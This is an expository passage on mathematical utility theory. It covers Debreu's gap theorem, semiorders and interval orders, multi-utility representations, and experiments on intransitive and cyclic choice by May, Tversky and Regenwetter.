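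Economists want the utility function to be continuous so that it has a maximum among the bundles a consumer can afford. With a fixed income and positive prices, the consumer can afford only a limited set of bundles, and Fishburn notes that a continuous utility function reaches its highest value somewhere in that set. Without continuity, there might always be a better bundle that the consumer could also afford.

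### The error and the gap theorem

An order-dense set guarantees a utility function, but the function may jump where the preference is smooth. Suppose someone prefers more money to less, and take the rational amounts as reference options. The weighted score represents this preference but jumps at every rational amount. For example, the €5 reference option counts as a loss for amounts just below €5 and as a win for amounts just above it, so the score rises at €5 by twice that option's weight. The amount of money itself is a continuous utility function for the same preference, so the jumps come only from how we assigned the numbers.

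Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*, reports that Debreu noted an error in his 1954 proof ten years later and corrected it in "Continuity properties of Paretian utility" (1964). Ouwehand does not quote the faulty line, but the correction shows that the problem was in the step that turns an existing utility function into a continuous one. According to Knoblauch, most of the work in the 1964 characterisation is in that step.

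Fishburn's book supports the same conclusion. Its existence proof, which resembles Debreu's Lemma II, does not use the 1964 result. The book uses that result only when it discusses continuity. So the mistake concerned the continuity of the utility function and did not affect the claim that a utility function exists.

Debreu's correction concerns gaps in the set of utility values. A gap is an interval that contains no utility value, has utility values on both sides, and cannot be extended without including one. In an example of Fishburn's, the options are the real numbers x from 0 to 2, with utility x when x ≤ 1 and x + 1 when x > 1. The utility values are then the numbers from 0 to 1 and those above 2, up to 3. The gap runs from 1 to 2 and includes 2 but not 1, since 1 is a utility value and 2 is not.

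Such half-open gaps are the harmful ones. If the options were the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with utility equal to the number, both 1 and 2 would be utility values. The gap between them would be open, meaning it includes neither end, and would reflect a real break in the options.

The gap theorem states that for any set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that every gap in the values of g is open. If S is the set of values of a utility function u, then g(u) represents the same preference.

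Open gaps do not prevent a utility function from being continuous. A utility function is continuous if, for every number r, the options with utility below r form an open set, and so do the options with utility above r. If r is the utility of some option y, the options with utility below r are those worse than y, which form an open set because the preference is continuous. If r lies in an open gap, the upper end of the gap is the utility of some option z, and the options with utility below r are those worse than z. For any other r, the set of options with utility below r is empty, the whole space, or a union of open sets of this kind.

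In Fishburn's example, take r = 1.5. The options with utility below r are the numbers from 0 to 1, including 1. This set is not open, because it contains 1 but leaves out numbers above 1 that are arbitrarily close to it. No option has a utility equal to the upper end of the gap, so there is no suitable z.

Closing each half-open gap by shifting down everything above it works for one gap but can fail when there are infinitely many. For example, the jumps in the weighted score for money add up to the full distance from its lowest value to its upper limit, so removing them all would give every amount of money the same utility.

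Debreu's proof runs to four pages, and Ouwehand calls it long and complicated, which is why textbooks such as Fishburn's leave it out. Ouwehand instead slightly modifies the construction for countable sets, starting with a countable order-dense subset of S that includes both ends of every jump and assigning numbers to its elements one at a time. The first element gets 1/2. An element between earlier ones gets the midpoint of its two nearest neighbours' numbers. An element above all earlier ones gets the number halfway between the highest so far and 1, and an element below all earlier ones gets half the lowest number so far.

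Taking midpoints prevents avoidable gaps. Suppose we split the countable set into a lower part and an upper part, where the lower part has no highest element or the upper part has no lowest. Suppose also that there is a gap between the numbers assigned to the two parts. As the construction goes on, the numbers on each side come as close as we like to the edges of the gap. New elements must still arrive between the nearest ones, because at least one part has no end element. Eventually one of them gets a midpoint inside the gap. But that element belongs to one of the two parts, so its number cannot be there, and the gap cannot exist.

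Each remaining gap lies between a highest element below and a lowest element above, and it is open because both ends are utility values. The utility of each element of S outside the countable subset is then the least upper bound of the numbers already assigned to the elements below it.

Several other proofs came between Debreu's and this one. Jaffray (1975), in *Existence of a Continuous Utility Function*, gave a four-page "elementary proof", which Ouwehand describes as similar in form. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, set out to prove continuity using only the order of the real numbers, without distances or arithmetic. Beardon (1992), in *Debreu's Gap Theorem*, gave another short proof of the gap theorem.

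Mehta had meanwhile avoided the gap theorem by filling the jumps. The proof inserts a copy of an open interval of real numbers into each jump, so that some member of a countable set lies strictly between any two ranked options. For each ranked pair from that countable set, a theorem by Leopoldo Nachbin supplies a continuous function that never decreases as the options get better. It is 0 for everything no better than the lower member of the pair, and 1 for everything at least as good as the upper one. Mehta adds these functions together with rapidly shrinking weights, as in our weighted score, but each function now rises continuously instead of in a step. The sum is therefore continuous, and it remains so when we remove the inserted intervals.

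Herden and Mehta (1996), in *Open gaps, metrization and utility*, showed that the gap theorem and the theorem on continuous utility functions can each be used to prove the other. A later paper, *Topologies for the Continuous Representability*, identifies which topologies guarantee a continuous utility function for every continuous, complete and transitive preference, within a broad class called completely regular spaces. In these spaces, separability is necessary but not sufficient. The additional condition again involves countability, limiting certain chains of sets that are both open and closed to a countable number.

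### Debreu's assumptions and Fishburn's wording

Debreu's theorems are about complete and transitive weak preferences. The review in the Suppes archive uses the term "complete ordering", Mehta states the second countable theorem for a complete preorder, and Droganova and Iliev describe Debreu's subject as a "complete set of preferences". Debreu did not assume asymmetry and negative transitivity by name. That wording comes from Fishburn, sixteen years after the 1954 theorem.

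Despite the change of wording, Theorem 3.1 still applies to every preference that Debreu considered, because the strict part of a complete and transitive weak preference is always a weak order. It also gives a utility function for strict preferences that Debreu's completeness assumption excludes, such as those of a person who cannot compare Cork with Ayr, as long as those preferences form a weak order with a countable order-dense subset.

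## Indifference that is not transitive

Order density and continuity do not yield a utility function when a person's preferences are not a weak order. For example, someone might prefer $955 to $950 but be unable to rank either against $1,080. These preferences seem reasonable enough, and several weaker kinds of numerical representation can accommodate them.

### Differences too small to notice

Fishburn's book quotes the economist Armstrong, who in 1950 attributed intransitive indifference to "the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind". The psychologist Duncan Luce built a theory on this idea and illustrated it with an example in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956). *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes that example.

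Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 has five. The person cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but they prefer cup 0.

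Negative transitivity fails somewhere in the row. Suppose cup 130 is the first that the person finds worse than cup 0. Then they prefer cup 0 to cup 130, but cup 129 ties with both. Jamison and Lau (1973) note in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that Luce's theory allows for imperfect discrimination between options that are close together.

Luce called such preferences semiorders. The person prefers x to y only when x's value exceeds y's by more than some threshold. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, traces the idea back further, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

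### Utility with a fixed threshold

If we measure utility in units of the threshold, the representation is

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + 1.

Any preference of this form satisfies two conditions, each involving up to four options:

- The Ferrers condition: if x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
- Semitransitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then for every w, x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

For the Ferrers condition, whichever of x and z has the higher utility is more than 1 above both y and w, so it beats both. For semitransitivity, x beats w if u(w) ≤ u(y), and w beats z if u(w) > u(y).

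Semitransitivity is a weaker condition than negative transitivity. Under negative transitivity, if x ≻ y, no third option can tie with both. Semitransitivity allows such ties, but if x ≻ y ≻ z, no option can tie with all three.

A semiorder is a preference that satisfies these two conditions and in which no option beats itself. Scott and Suppes proved that every semiorder on a finite set has a representation with a threshold of 1. Their proof starts by recovering a finer ranking from the preferences, in which x ranks at least as high as y if x beats everything y beats and everything that beats x also beats y.

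This ranking is complete because no two options give conflicting evidence about how to rank x and y. Suppose x beats some option a that y does not beat, while y beats some option b that x does not beat. Then x ≻ a and y ≻ b, so the Ferrers condition requires x ≻ b or y ≻ a, a contradiction. The same argument works for the options that beat x and y. In the remaining case, x beats some a that y does not beat, but loses to some b that does not beat y. Then b ≻ x ≻ a, so semitransitivity requires b ≻ y or y ≻ a, again a contradiction.

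In the row of coffee cups, the person prefers cup 0 to cup 130 but not to cup 129, so cup 129 ranks above cup 130. They cannot taste the difference between cups 129 and 130, but we can infer from their other answers which one they would like better if they could.

Scott and Suppes then assign numbers from the worst option upwards, giving the same number to options that compare identically with all others. The worst gets 0, and options that tie with it get increasing fractions below 1. Each later option's number must be more than 1 above that of the highest option it beats and at most 1 above that of the lowest option it ties with. So it gets 1 plus a weighted average of those two options' numbers, with the weight shifting towards the higher number at each step to keep the numbers increasing. An option that beats every earlier one gets a number more than 1 above the previous option's.

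For example, four cups A, B, C and D are in order of increasing sugar. The person cannot distinguish neighbouring cups but prefers the less sweet cup in every other pair. D gets 0, and C, which ties with D, gets 1/2. B beats D and ties with C, so it gets 1 + (1/3)(0) + (2/3)(1/2) = 4/3. A beats C and ties with B, so it gets 1 + (1/4)(1/2) + (3/4)(4/3) = 17/8.

| Pair | Difference in utility | Preference |
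|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.79 | none |
| B and C | 0.83 | none |
| C and D | 0.50 | none |
| A and C | 1.63 | A |
| B and D | 1.33 | B |
| A and D | 2.13 | A |

The utilities 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0 would also work. But squaring them would put A more than 1 above B and wrongly turn their tie into a preference. An increasing transformation can therefore break the representation, so the sizes of the gaps now carry some information. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, argue that just noticeable differences determine a utility function almost uniquely. They also compare utility between people by dividing each person's utility by that person's just noticeable difference.

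Scott and Suppes point out that an experimenter can check whether a finite preference is a semiorder by looking at just four options at a time. Real discrimination is less sharp than in this model. A psychologist would define a just noticeable difference by how often people detect it. In 1959, Luce proposed a second theory, which laid the foundations for models of discrete choice. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines the two theories in one model.

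### Thresholds that vary

A fixed threshold cannot represent every case of vague preference. Suppose the person funding a project prefers $960 to $955 and $955 to $950, but cannot rank any of the three against $1,080. This violates semitransitivity. Fishburn warns that such failures are likely when people have an ideal amount in mind and the options lie on both sides of it.

In an interval order, each option can have its own threshold. Option x has an interval from u(x) to u(x) + σ(x), where σ(x) is positive, and the person prefers x to y exactly when x's whole interval lies above y's. The following intervals fit the four sums.

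| Sum | Interval |
|---|---|
| $960 | 4 to 5 |
| $955 | 2 to 3 |
| $950 | 0 to 1 |
| $1,080 | 0 to 5 |

The wide interval for $1,080 overlaps all the others, as if the person had only a rough idea of its value. Fishburn proves that a preference on a countable set has an interval representation if and only if no option is preferred to itself and the Ferrers condition holds. Luce's original theory already let the just noticeable difference depend on the level of utility, but interval orders also allow two options with the same u to have different thresholds.

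Some infinite semiorders also need varying thresholds. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, give an example of Fishburn's in which the options are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a further option, ω. The person prefers the larger of two numbers if they differ by more than 1, and prefers ω to every number. With a fixed threshold of 1, the utilities of 1, 3, 5 and so on would each be more than 1 above the last, so no real number would be high enough to be the utility of ω. With varying thresholds, we can give each number n the utility n/(n + 1) and an interval that ends at the utility of n + 1, and give ω the utility 1. Induráin and Candeal (2011), in *Semiorders and thresholds of utility discrimination*, determined in general when a semiorder has a representation with a fixed threshold.

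Making such a representation continuous is harder than it was for weak orders. Debreu's gap theorem lets us remove half-open gaps by stretching and squeezing the number line, which is harmless when only the order of the numbers matters. With a threshold, squeezing can bring two utilities that were more than 1 apart to within 1 of each other. Estevan proves a version of the gap theorem for bounded semiorders, in which no sequence of strict preferences rises or falls forever. If such a semiorder satisfies certain necessary conditions, its utilities can be adjusted to remove the half-open gaps without changing which differences exceed the threshold. For some semiorders that violate those conditions, we can make the jumps as small as we like but cannot eliminate them.

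### Preferences that leave options unranked

Now suppose the person also prefers $1,080 to $1,085, because $1,085 is further from the ideal of $1,000, but cannot rank either against $950 or $955. The Ferrers condition fails because $955 ≻ $950 and $1,080 ≻ $1,085, but neither $955 ≻ $1,085 nor $1,080 ≻ $950 holds. Therefore, no assignment of intervals can represent these preferences.

The kind of indirect evidence used to rank the coffee cups is contradictory here. The person prefers $955 to $950 but does not prefer $1,080 to $950, which suggests that $955 is better than $1,080. They also prefer $1,080 to $1,085 but do not prefer $955 to $1,085, which suggests that $1,080 is better than $955.

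The preferences are still a strict partial order, meaning they are transitive and no option beats itself. Counting the possible patterns of answers shows how much each relaxation allows. Three options have 27 possible patterns, and four have 729.

| Kind of preference | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | 13 | 75 |
| Semiorder | 19 | 183 |
| Interval order | 19 | 207 |
| Strict partial order | 19 | 219 |

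Allowing a fixed threshold more than doubles the number of acceptable patterns for four options. Letting the threshold vary adds the 24 patterns in which one option ties with each of the other three, which are strictly ranked among themselves. The remaining 12 strict partial orders all consist of two separate pairs, like the four sums above.

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any strict partial order can be extended to a ranking without ties that keeps all the original preferences. We take two unranked options and place one above the other, say $950 above $1,080. Transitivity then requires $950 and everything ranked above it to go above $1,080 and everything ranked below it, which gives the ranking $955, $950, $1,080, $1,085. This step cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require $1,080 to have been above $950 already. For a finite set, we repeat the step until every pair is ranked.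 For an infinite set, the proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, to show that some extension ranks every pair.

If the set is countable, the extended ranking has a utility function u. But u is only a one-way representation of the original preferences, because x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y) but not the reverse. For example, if we assign 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the options in the ranking above, $950 gets a higher number than $1,080, although the person does not prefer it.

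We cannot recover the preferences from such numbers, because a higher number may reflect either a preference or an arbitrary choice in the extension. Equal numbers still rule out a strict preference but, as before, we cannot tell from them whether the options are equally good or incomparable. One-way representations are still useful for making choices. As Aleskerov and colleagues note, the person prefers no other option on a menu to the one with the highest number.

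On a countable set, preferences have a one-way representation as long as they contain no cycle of any length. This condition is weaker than a strict partial order because it does not require transitivity. For example, a person with a ≻ b ≻ c and a ~ c can have such a representation.

On uncountable sets, by contrast, even a one-way representation may not exist. Szpilrajn's theorem supplies a ranking for a set of any size, but the ranking may have no utility function. For example, lexicographic preferences over milk and rice already rank every pair, so a one-way representation of them would be an ordinary utility function, which does not exist. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) therefore claims too much when it infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that at least one utility function can represent any incomplete preference.

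### Several utility functions at once

One extension adds arbitrary preferences, but comparing several extensions shows which preferences are arbitrary. Here are two functions for the four sums.

| | $955 | $950 | $1,080 | $1,085 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| v | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Both functions rank $955 above $950 and $1,080 above $1,085, but the two rankings differ on every other pair. If we define x ≻ y to mean that both functions give x a higher number than y, we recover exactly the person's preferences.

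This works for any strict partial order on a countable set. For each unranked pair, Szpilrajn's construction can start by placing either option above the other. If we take one extension with each ordering for every such pair, the resulting utility functions all give the same ranking of two options only when the person prefers one to the other.

In the usual definition of a multi-utility representation, x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in a set. The person then strictly prefers x to y when every function gives x at least as high a number as y and at least one gives x a higher number. If every function gives x and y the same number, the person finds them equally good. If one function gives x the higher number and another gives y the higher number, the person cannot compare them. A set of functions can therefore distinguish indifference from incomparability, which a single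 utility function cannot do.

Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, proved that continuous representations of this kind exist for preferences that are "not too incomplete". The functions form a vector, so each option gets a list of numbers instead of one. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that surprisingly weak conditions suffice unless the set of functions has to be finite. A finite set is always enough when there are finitely many options. The smallest number of rankings needed is called the dimension of the order, and it is two for the four sums.

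A parallel theory deals with lotteries, which offer prizes with given probabilities. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a similar theory for people who cannot compare every pair of lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the other standard axioms and show that a set of utility functions represents the preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Their result requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes does.

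Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that some functions in such a set can give two lotteries equal expected utilities even when the person strictly prefers one. Maximising one of these functions could therefore lead to choosing the worse lottery. Evren identifies the preferences for which a compact set of continuous functions avoids this problem.

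Aryal's December 2025 paper describes all the admissible functions together instead of selecting a representative set. For the four sums, a function is admissible if u($955) ≥ u($950) and u($1,080) ≥ u($1,085). Adding two admissible functions, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another admissible function, so they form a cone. Aryal shows that if the set of options is finite and weak preference is transitive, then x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the cone. Finitely many linear inequalities define the cone, so linear programming can test whether x ≿ y.

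### Weak discrimination or incomparability?

These representations suggest two explanations for intransitive indifference. People may have a true ranking that they cannot perceive precisely, or they may have no ranking of some pairs. The small-improvement test is a way to investigate this.

In this test, we slightly improve one of two tied options, as when we added ten euros to the Cork holiday. If the person prefers the improved Cork holiday to the original but still has no preference between the improved one and Ayr, Cork and Ayr were not exactly equally good. But this does not establish that they are incomparable, because with a threshold of 1, the utilities 0 for Cork, 0.6 for Ayr and 1.2 for Cork plus ten euros fit all three answers.

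Semitransitivity suggests a stronger test. Suppose the person prefers Cork plus twenty euros to Cork plus ten, and Cork plus ten to Cork alone. If Ayr ties with all three, no fixed threshold can explain the answers, although an interval order could still fit them if Ayr's value is especially vague.

To rule that out as well, suppose we add ten euros to each holiday and the person prefers each improved holiday to the original. The Ferrers condition then requires them to prefer Cork plus ten euros to Ayr, or Ayr plus ten euros to Cork. If they have neither preference, no set of thresholds attached to individual options fits their answers.

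A defender of the hidden ranking has one more reply, which is that the threshold depends on the pair. It is easy to see that Cork with ten euros is better than Cork without, but hard to judge small differences between two unlike places. Aleskerov and colleagues show that a representation with pair-specific thresholds,

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) − u(y) > ε(x, y),

exists for every preference without cycles on a countable set, where ε(x, y) is never negative and is the same in both directions. So if someone's strict preferences contain no cycle, they can never refute the claim that a hidden ranking lies behind them.

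But the person's answers may not support the claim of a hidden ranking either. In the coffee example, the answers determine how the cups rank, and a chemist could confirm that the ranking follows the amount of sugar. For the four sums, six rankings without ties fit the answers equally well. Weak discrimination is therefore a good explanation when indirect comparisons agree. When they conflict, the hidden ranking is an extra assumption, and it is safer to treat the options as incomparable.

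The same person can have both kinds of tie. Someone who cannot compare Cork with Ayr may also not care about one cent but care about a thousand. Ordinary multi-utility cannot describe that second kind of tie as indifference, because if every function gives x at least as high a value as y, and y at least as high a value as z, then every function gives x at least as high a value as z. *Partial representations of orderings* (2017) makes this point about semiorders and interval orders. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, instead use a collection of sets of utility functions. The person finds x at least as good as y when every function in at least one of the sets gives x at least as high a value as y. Different sets can support different comparisons, so weak preference can be both incomplete and intransitive.

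## Do people choose in cycles?

Semiorders, interval orders and partial orders all give up negative transitivity, but none allows a cycle of strict preferences. A cycle rules out even a one-way representation. Most early experiments found no sign of cycles. *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968) lists three that support transitivity and one, by Kenneth May, that casts some doubt on it when the options have several attributes.

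### Three marriage candidates

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that observed cycles make utility theory a poor description of many economic choices. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice*, describe May's experiment, in which he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners.

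| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen of the 62 students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No one had the opposite cycle. May suggested that these students chose whichever candidate was better on more attributes. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone.

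Chance alone would produce about as many cycles as the 17 observed. Three forced choices have eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce 15.5 cycles on average. The direction of the cycles is stronger evidence against chance, because all 17 ran the same way, and the probability of that with random cycles is 1 in 65,536.

Careless mistakes are a more serious alternative explanation. Someone who ranks the candidates by intelligence has the order A, B, C, and a single mistake on A against C produces the cycle that May found. Ranking by looks (B, C, A) or by wealth (C, A, B) is also one mistake away from the same cycle. But if students make mistakes equally often on every question, the chance of making only the required mistake is at most 4 in 27, so we would expect at most about nine cycles among 62 students. Some of the 17 students who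 chose in a cycle were probably counting attributes, as May thought.

### A cycle from small differences

A person can also reach a cycle by ignoring small differences. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagine a Mr. S., who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers being a full professor to being an associate professor, because the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and he prefers associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

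In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) studied a precise version of this rule, called a lexicographic semiorder. The person compares two options on the more important attribute and chooses the better one if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the person chooses the option that is better on the second attribute. Neither lexicographic preferences nor semiorders have cycles, but this combination of the two can have them.

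Tversky used five gambles. Each pays a prize with the stated probability and otherwise pays nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone picks the gamble with the larger prize whenever the chances of winning differ by no more than 2/24, and otherwise picks the one with the better chance. The chances in neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so this person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the chances for a and e differ by 4/24, so the person prefers e to a, completing a cycle.

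Tversky thought that people make such choices outside the laboratory too. A customer intends to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible increase. Then a radio adds $47 and power brakes add $64. The customer ends up with a car costing $2,593, but might still prefer the simplest car to one with all the extras for $504 more.

These rules take the attributes one at a time, judge how much each difference matters, and add up the judgements. Giving each option a total score and comparing the totals can never produce a cycle. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, adding up judged differences is sure to avoid cycles only if the weight of each difference is proportional to its size, in which case it gives the same choices as comparing totals. May's students broke proportionality by counting every advantage equally,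 however large, and the rule for the gambles breaks it by counting small differences in probability as zero.

Missing information can also lead to cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave more weight to an attribute when they knew its value for both options. Suppose three students are competing for a scholarship. X has an A in English and a B in mathematics, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in mathematics and a B in history. Someone who relies mainly on the shared subject will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

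### Building a preference from repeated choices

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. One cyclic set of answers may therefore be an accident, and an experimenter has to ask each question many times. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person chooses x when offered x and y. If the experimenter does not accept "no preference" as an answer, P(x, y) + P(y, x) = 1. We can then define strict preference by

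x ≻ y if and only if P(x, y) > 1/2.

This relation is always asymmetric, because P(x, y) and P(y, x) cannot both exceed one half. So if it is not a weak order, it must violate negative transitivity.

Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that anyone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also chooses a over c at least half the time. If x ≿ y means P(x, y) ≥ 1/2, this condition is transitivity of ≿, which is equivalent to negative transitivity of ≻. So for a finite set of options, weak stochastic transitivity holds if and only if there is a utility function u with u(x) > u(y) exactly when the person chooses x over y more than half the time.

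Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the size of the probabilities. If P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least one half, P(a, c) must be at least as large as each of them. Suppose someone chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. These choices satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one, which requires at least 90% for a over c.

The strong condition holds whenever the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their utilities and rises with it, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a has at least as much utility as b, and b at least as much as c, the difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either. The weak condition guarantees only that utilities can be assigned so that the option chosen more often in each pair has the higher utility.

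### What Tversky's subjects chose

In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept only the eight students who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually took e over a.

Those eight students came back for five weekly sessions and chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. Cards showed the chances of winning as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences easy to overlook. At the end of a session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

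The table shows how many times out of 20 one student, Subject 1, chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| b | | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| c | | | 16 | 12 |
| d | | | | 17 |

The numbers are below 10 only for a against d, a against e, and b against e. These are the only pairs whose chances of winning differ by more than 2/24, so the rule with a threshold of 2/24 correctly predicts the majority choice in all ten pairs.

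Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and a statistical test rejected the condition for five of them. One student explained afterwards that the difference between neighbouring gambles was small, so they chose the larger prize, while the difference between a and e was big, so they chose the higher probability. The student was asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, and didn't think so but was not sure.

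A second experiment used college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screening, and Tversky then designed sets of applicants to suit these students' estimated thresholds. Each student made each choice three times. Of the triples of applicants, 30.7% were intransitive, compared with an expected 19.9% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under the lexicographic semiorder.

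Tversky tested the screened students on new choices, so the screening does not undermine the evidence that these particular students had cycles. But because of the screening, six out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. Tversky also gave the screening questions to 36 other students, and 13 met the criterion. Only six met it when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the prizes were lower and closer together. How often people choose in cycles therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter spaces the options.

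Even a person whose true probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity may violate it by chance in 20 repetitions. To test for this, Tversky compared the size of the violations with a chi-square distribution, but this distribution is generally wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie on its boundary. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with the correct distribution in 1985, and only one violation remained significant. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models using Bayesian methods, and their results again supported Tversky's conclusions.

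### Consistent rankings that change

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that even a genuine violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that a person's preferences are cyclic. In their example, a dissertation adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
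|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni center | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni center |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni center | library |

Over the term, the adviser chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Yet on any given day the adviser has a consistent ranking. This is a Condorcet cycle with days in place of voters. Ranking May's marriage candidates by each of the three attributes gives the same pattern.

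Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a random-preference model, which they call a mixture model. On each occasion, the person has some ranking without ties, drawn from a probability distribution over all the possible rankings, and chooses accordingly. P(x, y) is then the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. The model allows any distribution, but it still implies the triangle inequality,

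P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose a person ranks x above y on 90% of occasions and y above z on 90%. Each ranking fails on 10% of occasions, so both hold on at least 80%. On those occasions the person also ranks x above z, so P(x, z) must be at least 80%. In general, P(x, z) must be at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The adviser's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. For up to five options, forced-choice probabilities fit the random-preference model exactly when they satisfy every triangle inequality. With five options, there are 20 of these inequalities.

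Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values*, compare the random-preference model with two others. The random-preference model treats variation in a person's choices as a real change in what the person wants. The other two assume a single fixed ranking and treat departures from it as errors. The weak utility model requires at least half of the choices in each pair to follow the ranking, and the high certainty model requires at least nine tenths.

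Subject 1 chose a over c 14 times, c over e 12 times and a over e only 3 times. Since 14 + 12 − 3 = 23, which is more than 20, these counts violate a triangle inequality. They also violate five others, but all the violations are small, and sampling error alone could easily explain them (p = 0.34). Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues count only one of these six results as significant, though another was borderline (p = 0.05).

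They also ran a new experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, whom they did not screen. Each student saw three sets of gambles and chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation. In the second, every gamble had the same average winnings, $8.80. In the third, the prizes were gift certificates for things such as coffees or films. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two violated the model significantly, about as many as one would expect from a test with a 5% error rate. But both came from the same student, with p below 0.01 each time, so that student may well have had cyclic preferences.

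The authors conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled different people's answers, and found significant violations in only four. Pooled data are a weaker test of individuals, because the model describes a group of people with different rankings. In experiments that followed individuals, they found no significant violations among five people, but four among 12 gray jays.

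Fitting the model does not show that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone has the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a but makes a mistake one time in three. They choose a over b, b over c, and c over a with probability 2/3 each. The adviser's choice probabilities are the same, so no test based on these probabilities can tell the two apart. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer their own because it is simple and fits many data sets.

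The random-preference model does not restore the single utility function either. The adviser has a utility function on each day, based on distance, but no single function fits the choices for the whole term, because the majorities form a cycle. To predict the choices, we would need to know the day or keep several rankings with their probabilities.

### Evidence beyond choice frequencies

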